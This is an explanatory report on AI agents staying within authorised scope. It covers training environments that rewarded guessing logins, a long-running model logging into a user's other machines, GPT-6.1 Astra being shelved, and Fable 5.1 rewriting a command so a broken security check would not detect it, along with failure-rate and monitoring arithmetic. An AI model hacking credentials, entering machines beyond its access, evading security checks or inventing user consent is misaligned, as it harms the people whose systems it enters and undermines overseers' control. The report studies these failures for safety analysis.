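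Training can also teach the wrong disposition by accident. Anthropic found that some tasks in Claude Mythos 5.1's training showed a login screen but gave no password, which rewarded the model for guessing common ones. In new tests on systems without this flaw in training, all the production Claude models tried to guess login details every time, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. Anthropic found that around half of its training environments for computer use rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. It removed these environments from future training runs until it could improve them.

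Long sessions make it harder for a model to stay within its authorised scope, because that scope is an instruction and OpenAI's models retained instructions less well as sessions grew longer. A user's limit has to hold for days, across thousands of commands. Training helped, but in OpenAI's replay of earlier failures, the long-running model detected that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines without good reason. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI judged this low-severity and restored limited access. In the several weeks from then to July 20, it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

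### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, partly because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as OpenAI's Saachi Jain put it (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also cited the lapses in honesty mentioned earlier. OpenAI was expected to build the model into ChatGPT and Codex, where it would handle complex tasks with less human help.

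Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

The two aims conflict because an obstacle can be a fault to fix, a limit to respect, or both. Anthropic describes a malfunctioning security check that blocked all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not detect it. Although the check was broken, it was still a security check, so the model should have reported the fault and waited. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks can easily teach it to treat every limit as a fault.

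OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends reports the model's failure rate or the rate OpenAI would have accepted.

### A low rate over millions of actions

A low failure rate can still mean many failures if agents act often enough. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 is "under 0.01%", treated here as exactly 0.01%, or one completion in 10,000. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each produce 5,000 completions a day, roughly the pace of the Harvard agents if each completion issues one command.

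- The agents produce 5 million completions a day, of which 500 get around a restriction.
- If one in 100 of those has an effect that nobody can undo, there are five irreversible effects a day.
- If an automated classifier blocks 89% of them, as Anthropic's did with the dangerous commands in its study, about four a week still get through.

The 500 is an upper limit, since the true rate may be much lower, and the one in 100 is only an assumption. But the monitor may have missed some cases, and the last step may be too optimistic. Anthropic's classifier often erred by concluding that the user had consented, and Fable 5.1 sometimes invented that consent, so the classifier could do worse on these acts than on dangerous commands in general.

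Testing can't easily show that the rate is low enough. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Even if none of the roughly 4,100 investigations in Anthropic's September audit had found a failure, the true rate could still be about one in 1,400. The company would need about 5.5 billion trials without an irreversible effect to show with the same confidence that the 1,000 agents, without help from a classifier, would cause less than one such effect a year on average. Anthropic accepts that some behaviour is too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

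The company can reduce the number of risky acts much more easily than it can measure such a low rate. If it let only ten of the 1,000 agents make irreversible changes, and those ten kept working at the same pace, the expected number of such accidents would fall about a hundredfold, whatever the true rate.
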